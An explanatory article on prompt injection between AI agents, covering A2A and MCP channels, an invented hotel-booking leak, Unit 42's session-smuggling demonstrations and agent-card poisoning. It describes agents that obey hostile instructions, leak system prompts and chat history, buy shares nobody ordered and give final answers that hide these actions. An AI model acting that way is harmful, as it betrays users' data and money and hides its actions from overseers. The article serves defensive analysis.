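# Prompt injection between AI agents, and why users do not see it

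## How one agent's message enters another model's context

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions in as the model's user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants them in an email, document or web page that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else.

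An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. Agents also pass work to one another. For example, a travel assistant may ask a hotel's agent about rooms, or a coding agent may have a second coding agent write tests. Each message enters the receiving model's context, so an attacker can put instructions in it. Agent-to-agent injection is indirect prompt injection in which the instructions arrive in text supplied by another agent. The attacker may own that agent or may only have misled it. The user typically sees their own request and the final answer, but little of what passed in between.

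### The agent loop

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model combines the user's request with some other material into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final response or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes a message for the user instead of another call.

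Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context, meaning all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, grows with every result. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence from the third result is still in the context when the model chooses its thirtieth call. If the context gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. In an early version, the model wrote a summary for this purpose, so a sentence that entered as tool output could be carried into the model's own writing.

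An agent can call another agent. OpenAI offers this as a beta feature of its API. A root agent (the general word is orchestrator) creates subagents and gives each a task. The subagents work in parallel, each in its own context, and the root agent combines what they return. They use the same model and tools as the root agent and can create subagents of their own. OpenAI sets no limit on how many levels of subagents there can be, though by default only three subagents run at once. Every message between agents has a short header with the message type, the name of the recipient's task and the sender, followed by a free-text payload.

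### One sequence, divided by markers

A developer who builds such a system works with separate messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. A chat template, a formatting rule specific to each model, joins these messages into one continuous sequence for the model and puts a special marker before each to show its role. Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers distinguish the system's instructions from a tool's output. The model's architecture does not separate the two, and the same attention mechanism processes both.

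Developers train models to follow instructions that appear in their context, not only to extract information from it, because this makes the models useful. The model has to work out, from the marker on the text and from the wording, whether a given sentence is an instruction to follow or just material to read. Training can make the model more likely to get this right, but it doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can look for wording that makes the model fail.

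Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the context is x = C(f, a), where f is the part the attacker does not control (the system text, the user's request, the tool definitions), a is the text the attacker supplies, and C is the process that embeds a in the rest, for instance by fetching an email. The attacker looks for the a that maximises P(y | C(f, a)), the probability that the model produces the output y the attacker wants. Because f already contains the names of the tools and the format for calling them, the injected text can steer the model towards a tool without describing how to use it.

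Models sometimes obey instructions in the content they read, but how often varies greatly between models. The study tested 80 pairs of a legitimate task and an attacker's task in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat settings, with the injected text placed in ordinary content such as emails and files. The best method used a second model to write and refine that text. It got Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to carry out the attacker's action in 45.2% of attempts, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, which is now several generations old. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment, for example by sending an email.

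Roles are of limited help because a role does not reliably identify a message's author. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses the user role both for what end users type and as "a catch-all" for other material that the model is supposed to have (OpenAI, 2025). The application sets the role, and the model cannot. Developers may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model wrote. Before the user has typed anything, Codex inserts two messages in the user role, one containing standing instructions that the program gathers from several sources and the other describing the local machine. When a hotel's agent replies to a travel assistant, the travel company's programmers decide which role the reply appears under, perhaps without much thought, and the hotel has no say.

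### The channels

An inter-agent message is any text that one agent produced and that ends up in another agent's context, even if it doesn't look like a message. At least five channels carry such text, and they differ mainly in where in the context the text appears.

- A delegated task. The orchestrator writes a description of the work and the subagent starts from it. Of all the channels this one gives an instruction the most natural cover, since the subagent expects to find orders there.
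- A reply. The subagent, or an outside agent, returns its findings and the program appends them to the orchestrator's context, usually as the result of a tool call. The orchestrator expects information here, but nothing in the format stops the other side from adding a request.
- An agent's description of itself. Before one agent can use another it has to know what the other does, and the description goes into its context too. Bolin shows the equivalent for tools: the name and description of every tool, including those from outside servers, stand near the top of the prompt, ahead of the user's request. Whoever writes the description gets text into the context before anyone has called the tool.
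- A shared file or memory. One agent writes notes and another reads them, perhaps days later. If the second agent's program loads the file as standing instructions, in the way that Codex gathers its own, the first agent's text arrives in the user role.
- A comment on a platform that other agents watch, such as an issue tracker for software. The first agent addresses nobody in particular. A second agent starts up because a comment has appeared, and reads it as part of its job.

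Two published standards cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an application to tools and data. A server offers a list of functions with descriptions, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, and the server returns a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. An agent publishes an agent card, a description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents send it tasks in ordinary language. The receiving agent runs its own loop, with its own model, tools and instructions, and can send questions back over several turns before it delivers a result. An MCP tool might be a plain lookup in a weather database, whereas an A2A agent is designed to interpret requests and compose answers. An MCP server can also have a language model behind it, and the model that reads the result may be unable to detect this.

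The returned text ends up in the same flat sequence whichever standard the developer picks, but the choice affects who is responsible for what. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A trust boundary lies between the components that one responsible party operates and everything else, and an agent's context regularly mixes text from both sides.

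### A travel assistant and a hotel agent

In an invented example, Maria asks a travel company's assistant to book a room in Lisbon for two nights in May, at no more than €150 a night. The assistant has tools for questioning a hotel's agent, reading Maria's stored profile and making a booking. The hotel's agent offers a suitable room. Its reply also contains a sentence asking whichever assistant is handling the booking for the guest's passport number and home address. The hotel does not need this information to hold the room.

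The table lists the sequence that the travel assistant's model works from, with the markers and text described in words. The last line is the message the model writes after reading all the others. The developer trace is the step-by-step record of messages and tool calls that the travel company's programmers can open in their tools and logs, and the chat view is what Maria sees.

| Line | What stands in the sequence | Developer trace | Chat view |
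|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System marker, then the model provider's own instructions | Not always | No |
| 2 | Names and descriptions of the three tools | Yes | No |
| 3 | Developer marker, then the travel company's instructions | Yes | No |
| 4 | User marker, then Maria's request | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Assistant marker, then a call to the hotel agent with the dates and the price limit | Yes | No |
| 6 | Tool marker, then the hotel agent's reply: a room at €140, breakfast included, and the sentence asking for passport number and address | Yes | No |
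| 7 | Assistant marker, then a call to read Maria's profile | Yes | No |
| 8 | Tool marker, then her name, passport number and home address | Yes | No |
| 9 | Assistant marker, then a booking call that contains all three | Yes | No |
| 10 | Tool marker, then the hotel's confirmation | Yes | No |
| 11 | Assistant marker, then the final message: room booked, with the dates and the price | Yes | Yes |

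The attack enters the model's context at line 6, and by line 9 the hotel has the data. The offer and the request follow a single marker in the same paragraph of the reply, and the model needs the offer to do its job.

Maria sees only lines 4 and 11. Everything in line 11 is true, and she has a room on the right dates and within her budget. The attack is a covert success, meaning that the agent carries out the injected action and the final answer shows no sign of it.

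The travel company's developers can see more, since lines 6 and 9 are both in their trace, but somebody has to check it. OpenAI notes in the Spec that developers may not know of the provider's system messages, which is why line 1 is marked only "not always". Some models also write out hidden reasoning before they act, and OpenAI shows developers and users at most a summary of it. If the model considered the hotel's request and decided that it looked routine, the developers may not be able to see that decision.

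The travel company's trace also does not show where the sentence came from before line 6. The hotel's owner may have written it into the agent's instructions, or the hotel may be honest and its agent may have repeated it from a guest review that an attacker posted. The reply would be identical in both cases, so only the hotel's own trace, on the far side of the trust boundary, could show which one happened.

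### How a program makes the chat view

A filter, usually a few lines of code, produces a chat view like Maria's. OpenAI's multi-agent guide includes one in its first sample program, which asks three agents to review a proposed code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The interface returns a list of items containing the actions that created the subagents, the messages between agents, any tool calls and the text that each agent wrote. The sample keeps an item only if it is a message, the root agent wrote it, and it belongs to the phase called the final answer. It then joins the text of those items and returns the result, leaving the other items in the list.

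A second sample in the same guide handles streaming text. It sends the root agent's text to a function named `render_to_user` and the subagents' text to `log_subagent_text`. This filter is looser than the first because it shows the user everything the root agent writes, not just its conclusion, but it still doesn't show the subagents' text.

These are samples, and a developer can show more. OpenAI writes in the Spec that users see their own messages, the assistant's replies and, in some cases, messages to and from tools. A product might tell Maria that the assistant was contacting the hotel, but she still wouldn't know what came back. The filter is reasonable, since few people want to read three subagents' working notes to get one code review. The developer can keep the full list for later inspection, though OpenAI's feature encrypts the text of messages between agents even in that list.

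Because of the filter, the user learns what happened in the intermediate steps only if the root agent's model includes it in the final message, and that model may itself have read the injected text and acted on it. Bolin notes that Codex's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, yet every turn ends with a short message about the work. The model writes this message, and the program does not derive it from a record of what changed.

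### What authority another agent's message should carry

OpenAI has published a rule that bears on line 6. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain of command in which every instruction has a level of authority and the higher level prevails in a conflict. The October 2025 edition of the Spec lists the levels from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can displace. Below these is "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. The model should ignore instructions found there "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it".

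Under this rule, the hotel's request for Maria's passport number is only information about what the hotel wants, because the reply came in as a tool message. The assistant could pass the request on to her, and it has no duty to comply. But if Maria had also told the assistant to give the hotel whatever it needs to confirm the room, she would have delegated some authority to the reply, and the model would have to judge whether that authority covers her passport number. Hotels do sometimes have a legitimate reason to ask for one. A user who phrases a request this broadly, as people do when they want a chore done, unknowingly makes it easier for an injected instruction to succeed.

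The rule is also an aim, since OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and lists obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a website among the risks it is trying to reduce. OpenAI has since revised the text. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026 that mostly concerned teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of the model's abilities. A larger update followed on 29 October 2026. According to the copy of OpenAI's notice in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, it reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and added material on human oversight. Neither notice mentions a change in the standing of tool output, but both are short summaries, so the current text may phrase the rule differently from the October 2025 wording given above.

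Delegation inside a tree of agents fits the rule less well. The October 2025 edition lists five roles for messages (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and none of them is for another agent. It also assigns authority within a single conversation, while a subagent starts a new one. Suppose a root agent reads a web page that contains an injected instruction. The page has no authority in the root agent's context, but the agent may be fooled and write the instruction into a task for a subagent. The subagent then receives the instruction under a header that marks it as a new task from its parent, and subagents are meant to carry out such tasks. The instruction now has more authority than it had on the web page, and the subagent's context may contain no trace of that page.

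OpenAI's multi-agent feature adds a block of text to the context of every agent in the tree. Developers cannot edit or remove this text. It tells each agent that it belongs to a team, that all members are equally intelligent and capable, and what the header of a message looks like. It contains no rule for a payload that conflicts with the user's request, so a developer who wants such a rule has to write it.

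## A research agent that slipped orders to a financial assistant

The hotel's agent in the Lisbon example had to fit its attack into one reply. The A2A protocol lets two agents exchange many messages during one task, and an attacker who runs one of the agents can use every exchange. In late 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack and named it agent session smuggling. A malicious agent accepts an ordinary request, sends its own instructions to the requesting agent while the task is still open, and then delivers the answer the user was waiting for.

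Unit 42 built two demonstrations around the same pair of agents. The financial assistant serves the user and has tools for reading a portfolio and buying shares. The research assistant, which the attacker controls, supplies market news. In one demonstration, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its tool definitions and the user's chat history. In the other, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 used Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, according to *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025), an article for the trade site eSecurity Planet.

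### How an A2A session keeps its state

In A2A, the agent that sends a request is called the client, and the agent that receives it is called the server or remote agent. Here the financial assistant was the client. A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's documentation from mid-2025, describes two ways a remote agent can respond. It can send a message, which ends the interaction, or open a task, a record of work that stays open until the agent completes it, rejects it, cancels it or fails. A task makes the exchange stateful, meaning that later messages can depend on earlier ones.

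Each piece of work in the exchange has a task ID, and a context ID groups the tasks and messages that belong to one conversation. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (June 2026 text) allows the remote agent to use the context ID to keep a conversation history, or its own language model's context, from one task to the next.

A remote agent that needs more information can pause a task. The specification illustrates this with a flight booking:

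1. The client asks the remote agent to book a flight and gives no details.
2. The remote agent opens a task, sets its status to "input required" and attaches a question about the departure and arrival cities.
3. The client sends the cities in a new message that carries the task's ID.
4. The remote agent resumes work, and it can pause again if it needs something else.

The remote agent can answer a request with a question, and the client then replies with more information, so the agent never has to initiate contact. By default, the client's call waits until the task finishes or pauses, so a question arrives while the client's program is waiting for a result. If the program appends whatever comes back to the model's context, questions and results both appear there as tool output, as the hotel's reply did at line 6 of Maria's booking.

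In agent session smuggling, as Unit 42 describes it, the client sends a normal request, and the remote agent sends extra instructions over one or more turns before returning the expected response. A remote agent with its own language model can read each of the client's answers and adapt its next request, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page has to guess beforehand how the model will react.

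### Seventeen rows between a question and its answer

In the data-leak demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant to retrieve their investment portfolio and profile, then asked for a briefing on news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant. By then the portfolio and profile were in the financial assistant's context, although they weren't needed to summarise the news.

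The financial assistant's activity log shows the query to the research assistant at row 10 and the research assistant's final result at row 28. Rows 11 to 27 alternate between tool calls and their results (labeled "function calls" and "function responses"), or about eight exchanges. According to Unit 42, the research assistant caused all of these exchanges, none of which were needed for the user's request.

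The research assistant got what it wanted by asking a series of apparently harmless clarification questions. The disguise suits the setting, since a human analyst might well ask what a client owns before writing them a market briefing. Over these rows the financial assistant gave up four kinds of material:

- its system instructions, which the developer had written;
- the list of tools it could use;
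- the schemas of those tools, meaning the exact names and arguments that a call needs;
- the chat history, which included what the user had asked about their own investments.

Unit 42 also checked the research assistant's log, which contained the financial assistant's capabilities, tool schemas and entire session history. This confirmed that the data had reached the attacker's side. In a real incident, the victim's developers could check only their own log.

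According to its specification, A2A is meant to let agents cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". In the demonstration, the research agent still got hold of all three. A2A doesn't require agents to reveal them, but its messages carry free text, which can include anything from a model's context.

### Ten shares that nobody ordered

The share-purchase demonstration starts with another request for news. Row 7 of the log contains the query to the research assistant, and row 12 contains the legitimate response, a news summary, as the user wanted. Between those rows, the research assistant sent what Unit 42 calls additional processing requirements, which made unrelated actions look like conditions for finishing the job. The financial assistant complied and called its `buy_stock` tool for ten shares.

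Unit 42 counts four additional actions in rows 8 to 11. Its screenshot shows the call to `buy_stock` and the response as separate rows, so the four rows may well be two tool calls and their results. The attack was short either way. It also depended on the attacker already knowing which tools the financial assistant had, from public information or an earlier leak like the one in the other demonstration.

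The research assistant had no access to the user's brokerage account, but it didn't need any because the financial assistant had legitimate access. The program that executed the purchase received a well-formed call from an agent with permission to make it. Security engineers would call the financial assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party that has none. Checking the financial assistant's credentials would not have stopped the purchase, because they were genuine.

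The purchase went through only because the tool placed the order without asking the user. Unit 42, which built both the attacker and the victim, chose that design, and a real broker might require the customer to confirm each order. The data leak depends much less on such choices. It requires only an assistant that has private material in its context and can write to an outside agent, as any assistant that delegates work to outside agents must. The leak, though less dramatic, would therefore probably work against more real products than the purchase would.

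### The developer's screen and the user's screen

Unit 42 ran the demonstrations in a web interface for developers. Its screenshots show the user's conversation with the financial assistant on the left and a list of internal events, including every exchange between the two agents, on the right. Unit 42 says the intermediate steps appear only because this interface displays every internal action, and that they "would likely remain invisible" in a production chatbot.

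If a finished product did hide them, the user in the data-leak case would see a portfolio, a second request and a market briefing. In the share-purchase case, the user would see a request for news and then the news. The briefing could be accurate in both cases, and both attacks would then be covert successes.

Unit 42 expects this of typical products, but it did not test either attack in a commercial chatbot or survey what such chatbots display. The expectation is reasonable, since OpenAI's sample code in the previous section drops the subagents' messages before anything reaches the user. But some products show tool activity, and Unit 42 varies in how firmly it states the claim. It uses "likely" in its sentence about production chatbots, but lists "undetectable to end users" among the attack's key properties in the same article, without qualification.

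Underhill reported the expectation as an observation, writing that the intermediate actions "were invisible in standard chat interfaces". He also wrote that the attack bypasses standard logging, but the demonstrations contradict this. The financial assistant's ordinary activity log recorded the whole exchange, and Unit 42 used that log to explain the attack. The unrequested calls and responses appeared in the usual format, with no label to separate them from the rest, so a developer would have to compare the log with the user's request to notice that something was wrong.

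The user might also notice the purchase outside the chat the next time they look at their portfolio, where ten unexpected shares would normally appear. But a leaked chat history changes nothing in the user's account, so they may never find out about the leak.

An investigator could ask the research assistant for its record of the exchange, but A2A gives little assurance that the record would be complete. A task can include a history of messages, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the remote agent decide which ones to keep there. It also forbids clients to rely on the agent keeping them all, unless the two sides have separately agreed to that. If the remote agent belongs to an attacker, the attacker can edit the history. The client's developers therefore need to keep their own complete log before they have any reason to suspect the other agent.

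### How far two demonstrations go

Unit 42's row numbers and screenshots show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many times it tried the attack or how often it succeeded. An attack that failed nineteen times out of twenty could have produced the same screenshots. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the article promotes three of its products. That is a reason to want independent replication, though not to doubt that the logged events took place.

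Unit 42 argues, in part, that a conversation is more dangerous than a single poisoned document because the attacker can adapt and build up false trust. The demonstrations don't test this, since Unit 42 did not report what happened when the research assistant put all its questions, or the order to buy, into one reply. The seventeen rows of the data leak at least fit a gradual approach, but the four rows of the purchase hardly do, and a single injected reply might have worked just as well.

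Unit 42 supports its claim by citing research by Nathaniel Li and colleagues on jailbreaks that people carry out over several turns. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something that its developers trained it to refuse. The financial assistant's developers had not trained it to refuse purchases or clarification questions, since both are part of its work. The jailbreak finding makes Unit 42's claim more plausible, but the two situations are too different for it to replace a test between agents.

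Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild when it published, but it calls the threat realistic because an attacker only has to get a victim agent to connect to a malicious one. How hard that is depends on how a client finds and chooses the agents it works with. The demonstrations don't show how hard it is, because Unit 42 had already connected the two agents.

The name has since acquired a second meaning. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation*, an entry in a vendor's list of risks, treats session smuggling as one way an agent can act under another's identity. But Unit 42's research assistant was the agent that the financial assistant meant to contact, and it misused that position without impersonating anyone.

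### Whether the attack needs A2A

Unit 42 writes that session smuggling exploits A2A's design "in ways that are not possible in MCP", because MCP servers generally handle each tool call separately without keeping a session history, and typically have no AI model that would let them adapt.

Both reasons apply to the servers people usually build, but "not possible" is too strong a claim about the protocol. A server's owner can put a language model behind it and store past calls in a database, and the client's context already holds the earlier results. A malicious MCP server could therefore return half an answer with a request to call again with more details about the user. If the model complied, the developer would find calls and responses alternating much as Unit 42 found in rows 11 to 27.

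The MCP specification did not rule out sessions either. The June 2025 edition, in force when Unit 42 published, let a server assign a session ID to a connection. A server could also use a feature called elicitation to ask the client's user for more information in the middle of its work. Client applications were supposed to make clear which server was asking and to let the user decline. Unit 42's contrast fits a simple tool server, but a hostile server could do more than the contrast suggests.

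A2A makes the attack easier to disguise. Remote agents are expected to ask their clients questions, so a string of them looks normal, but it would look odd from a simple lookup tool. Unit 42's stronger argument is that the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, but A2A exists largely to connect agents that different organisations run.

### What the A2A specification asks of a client

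Unit 42 says its research found no vulnerability in A2A itself, and that the technique would work on any stateful protocol in which agents trust one another by default. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a companion article from Palo Alto Networks, likewise attributes the risks to how people implement and use the protocol. Its credits include a coordination team from Google, which created A2A.

*Improving Google A2A Protocol*, a paper from May 2025, had already listed weaknesses in A2A, including overbroad access scopes, poor control over how long access tokens last, and missing consent flows. It proposes adding explicit consent steps and sending sensitive data directly from the user to the service that needs it, so that the agents in between never hold it. The paper reports that these changes substantially reduced leaks in tests with prompt injection. It predates version 1.0 of the protocol, so its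 criticisms may not apply to the current text, but the point about consent is directly relevant to Unit 42's demonstrations.

The June 2026 text of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the "input required" status to mean that the agent "requires additional user input to proceed". Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, has the same definition. In A2A messages, the role "user" marks anything the client sends to the server, and the client may be another agent, so the question doesn't have to go to the person who made the request. The rules for multi-turn exchanges require only that the client continue with a new message under the same IDs, and they don't require it to show anyone the question.

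Implementers have read this in different ways. In *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, a guide from the messaging-software vendor EMQX, the client agent prompts the user before resuming a paused task. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes a chain in which one broker asks another for more information and the second broker supplies it. The client at the start of the chain never sees the inner task's IDs. A user of the product EMQX describes would have a chance to wonder why a news service wanted their chat history, but a user of a chain like MuleSoft's would have it only if somebody had programmed the broker to pass the question up.

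A2A has a separate status, "authorization required", for a remote agent that needs a credential or a human approval before it can continue. The client may provide the authorization itself or ask a person, another agent or a service for it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, adds that this status grants nothing by itself and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. The guide is based on the specification as it stood in August. The June text's authorization section has no such wording, so the maintainers probably tightened it over the summer.

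Even the tighter wording would not have stopped the purchase of the ten shares. The authorization rules apply when a remote agent requests permission for something it is going to do. The research assistant instead got the financial assistant to make the purchase with its own tool, inside its own program, where A2A's rules do not apply.

The security section of the June text also deals mainly with impostors and intruders. Servers must authenticate every request and must not show clients tasks that belong to others, and clients should verify that they have reached the right server. The section has no guidance for a client whose correctly identified partner sends hostile text. Elsewhere in the document, the registration of A2A's data format requires implementations to sanitise user-provided content against injection attacks, but it doesn't explain how to do that for ordinary English that a language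 model is going to read. Ghumare comes closer when he advises developers to treat an agent's card as untrusted input, but his warning doesn't cover the conversation that follows.

Unit 42's statement that A2A has no vulnerability is defensible in a narrow sense, since the demonstrations didn't break the protocol's rules or bypass any checks. A2A also gives a pause for input a machine-readable status, "input required", so a client's program can recognise the pause and send the question to the user before the model answers it. The June text leaves that decision to each developer, and a developer who wants the conversation to run smoothly has a reason to let the model answer. Calling this a flaw in A2A or a gap that implementers have to fill is partly a matter of labels, and the user's position is the same either way.

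### The four defences Unit 42 recommends

Unit 42's first recommendation is out-of-band confirmation, in which the program pauses before a sensitive action and asks the user through a channel that the model cannot influence. This would have caught the purchase, but it would have caught the data leak only if the developers had also classed messages to the research assistant as sensitive. Users would find it tiresome to approve every such message.

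The second recommendation is context grounding. The client's program records the purpose of the user's original request and checks whether each incoming instruction still fits it, ending the session if the conversation strays too far. If the user asked for a market news briefing, an order to buy shares would be clearly off topic, but the check could miss a question about the user's holdings because it is much closer to the original request.

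Unit 42 also recommends that agents prove their identity before a session begins, for instance with cryptographically signed agent cards, but acknowledges that this does not stop a trusted agent from attacking its partner. Finally, it suggests showing users what the client agent is doing, through live logs, a display of tool calls or a visual sign that an instruction came from outside. A display of tool calls would reveal `buy_stock` at once. For the data leak, it might show only a series of messages to a research service, which is roughly what a user who asked for research would expect. Unit 42 does not report testing any of its four recommendations against its own demonstrations.

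## Agent descriptions and automatic discovery as channels for instructions

Unit 42 connected its two agents in advance, but an orchestrator with many possible helpers usually picks one by reading the descriptions their owners have written. In A2A this description is the agent card, a file the owner publishes at a standard address on its own web domain. Anyone who can register a domain can publish one. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry of agents, and that a card describes skills only through names, tags and examples. Matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a routing table the developer maintains or a call to a language model.

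*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes what happens when a model chooses which agent to call. The orchestrator's program first fetches the agents' cards and puts their free text, such as each agent's name, description and skills, into the model's context. As with tool descriptions, this text enters the context before the orchestrator has sent the other agent any messages. An attacker's agent might not even need to be chosen, because the model also reads the cards of the agents it rejects.

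### Winning the task with a description

In *Agent In the Middle*, the security company LevelBlue set up four dummy agents and a model to choose between them. The model's prompt consisted of its instructions, the names and descriptions of all four agents, and the user's question. One agent converted currencies, one reported the weather and one repeated whatever it received. The fourth, RogueAgent, had a description containing a claim that it was good at everything and a request to pick it every time.

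LevelBlue asked a model what one pound was worth in dollars. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but then chose RogueAgent for being supposedly better overall. An attacker who controls the chosen agent receives the user's question and any attached data, and can return a slightly wrong exchange rate. The user has no reason to suspect that a better-suited agent was available.

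That is a single run, but Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, measured how much wording alone affects which agent a model chooses. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book plane tickets, with competing cards for a ticketing agent. When one description was positive in tone and the other negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. Few owners would describe their own agent negatively, so a second trial with two descriptions of similar tone is more realistic. The models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time on average. In another trial, the researchers repeated the same description three times in one card, and the models chose that card 89.6% of the time.

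These cards swayed GPT-4o without containing any instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss them. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for such cards on the public internet. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards, of which two annotators judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent called Einstein and included, amid ordinary marketing text, a statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for anyone seeking crypto agents or blockchain tools. This one clear case was an attempt to win business, much like RogueAgent's.

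The survey could not cover cards in companies' private catalogues. The annotators also judged only the cards' text, so an agent with a harmless card could still behave badly. The small total suggests that few organisations had opened A2A agents to strangers at the time. For now, attacks through public cards are mostly a risk for systems that people are still building.

### Cards that give orders

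*One Agent to Rule Them All*, by Stav Cohen, describes a more damaging use of the same channel. An outside agent's card contains a hidden prompt injection, and the delegating agent's program copies the card's text into that agent's own instructions. Cohen is a researcher at the Technion and at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity's event page, *Black Hat SecTor*, lists the work as a talk at that security conference in Toronto.

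Where the program puts an agent card's text affects how much authority that text has. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a developer who pastes a stranger's agent card into their instructions to the model unintentionally gives that text more authority than the user's request.

According to the abstract, a malicious agent could then steal sensitive data, run phishing attacks, make the system unavailable and spread to other parts of it. Cohen writes that all of this looks to the user like "normal behavior of the system". The talk also covers getting the malicious agent installed by exploiting users' trust in language models and the models' tendency to invent things. Presumably a chatbot recommends an agent that doesn't exist, and the attacker publishes one under that name. The abstract supports the claim that such attacks can work, but it gives no success rates to show how reliably.

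The idea was not new. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) had listed a "Poisoned AgentCard" among the protocol's threats in April 2025, the month Google released A2A. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) later worked through one version in a simulated hotel booking:

1. Before any user makes a request, the host agent (the orchestrator) fetches and stores the cards of all its remote agents. The description in the hotel agent's card contains malicious instructions.
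2. A user asks for a hotel and gives a name, a city, dates and payment card details.
3. The host's program sends its model a prompt containing the request, every stored card and the list of available tools.
4. The model returns a plan with two steps. The first sends the full booking data to a web address named in the card, and the second passes the task to the hotel agent as usual.
5. The host's program carries out the plan.

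In Maria's booking, the hotel's agent asked for her passport number in its reply, but here the instruction is in the host's memory before the user types anything. If the hotel agent then makes the booking, the user gets a normal confirmation, and the theft is a covert success. The developer trace would show the transfer, but as a correctly formed call to a tool the developer had provided.

That tool could send data to any web address, which made the attack easy. Restricting the host to approved addresses would have blocked this version, though the hotel agent could still have asked for extra details as part of the booking. Keysight documents the simulation with recordings of network traffic but doesn't report how often the model complied. The company sells the simulated attack as part of a product for testing network defences.

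### What a signature proves

A2A lets an agent's owner sign its card. The signing program rewrites the card in a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then computes a signature from those bytes with the owner's private key. The client rewrites the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the content after signing, the check fails.

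Signing protects clients from altered or substituted cards. Such a card can redirect the client's calls to a different host or remove a requirement to authenticate, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents.

In AG2, signing cards and checking signatures are both optional. Under the specification, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, owners may sign their cards, and clients should verify signatures when they are present. An attacker can therefore try replacing a signed card with an unsigned one, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will not notice.

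The client also needs to know in advance whose keys it accepts. In Ghumare's sample code, the signature comes with a web address from which the client can fetch the public key. If a client trusted any key it found there, an attacker could supply both the card and the key, and the signature check would succeed.

When the client does all this properly, a valid signature proves that the holder of a known key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or safe for a model to read. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain instructions aimed at the orchestrator or false claims about the agent's abilities. RogueAgent's owner could have signed its card, and every check would have passed. Signatures help more when an attacker breaks into an honest company's website and replaces its card, provided the company keeps its signing key elsewhere.

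The text of an agent's card still has to be judged, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD to do this with fixed rules and a language model judge. The rules look for features such as invisible characters and unsupported superlatives. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can be wrongly approved but can't make it do anything else.

The judge's quality depends heavily on the model. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the annotators had found suspicious or malicious, along with 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would make it useless for automatic admission. When the researchers inserted attacks into copies of 60 real cards, the best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 invented malicious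 or suspicious cards. The researchers prepared these cards in advance, whereas an attacker could run a similar judge privately and rewrite a card until it passed.

### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist, a ServiceNow product that adds AI agents to the software companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello had found the attack earlier that year. Signed cards would not have helped, because the attacker never changed an agent's description.

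Now Assist agents can recruit each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. This is possible because, by default, the underlying model supports discovery, agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team, and newly published agents are discoverable. When an agent can't complete a task alone, a background component searches the team for one that can. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know this component exists.

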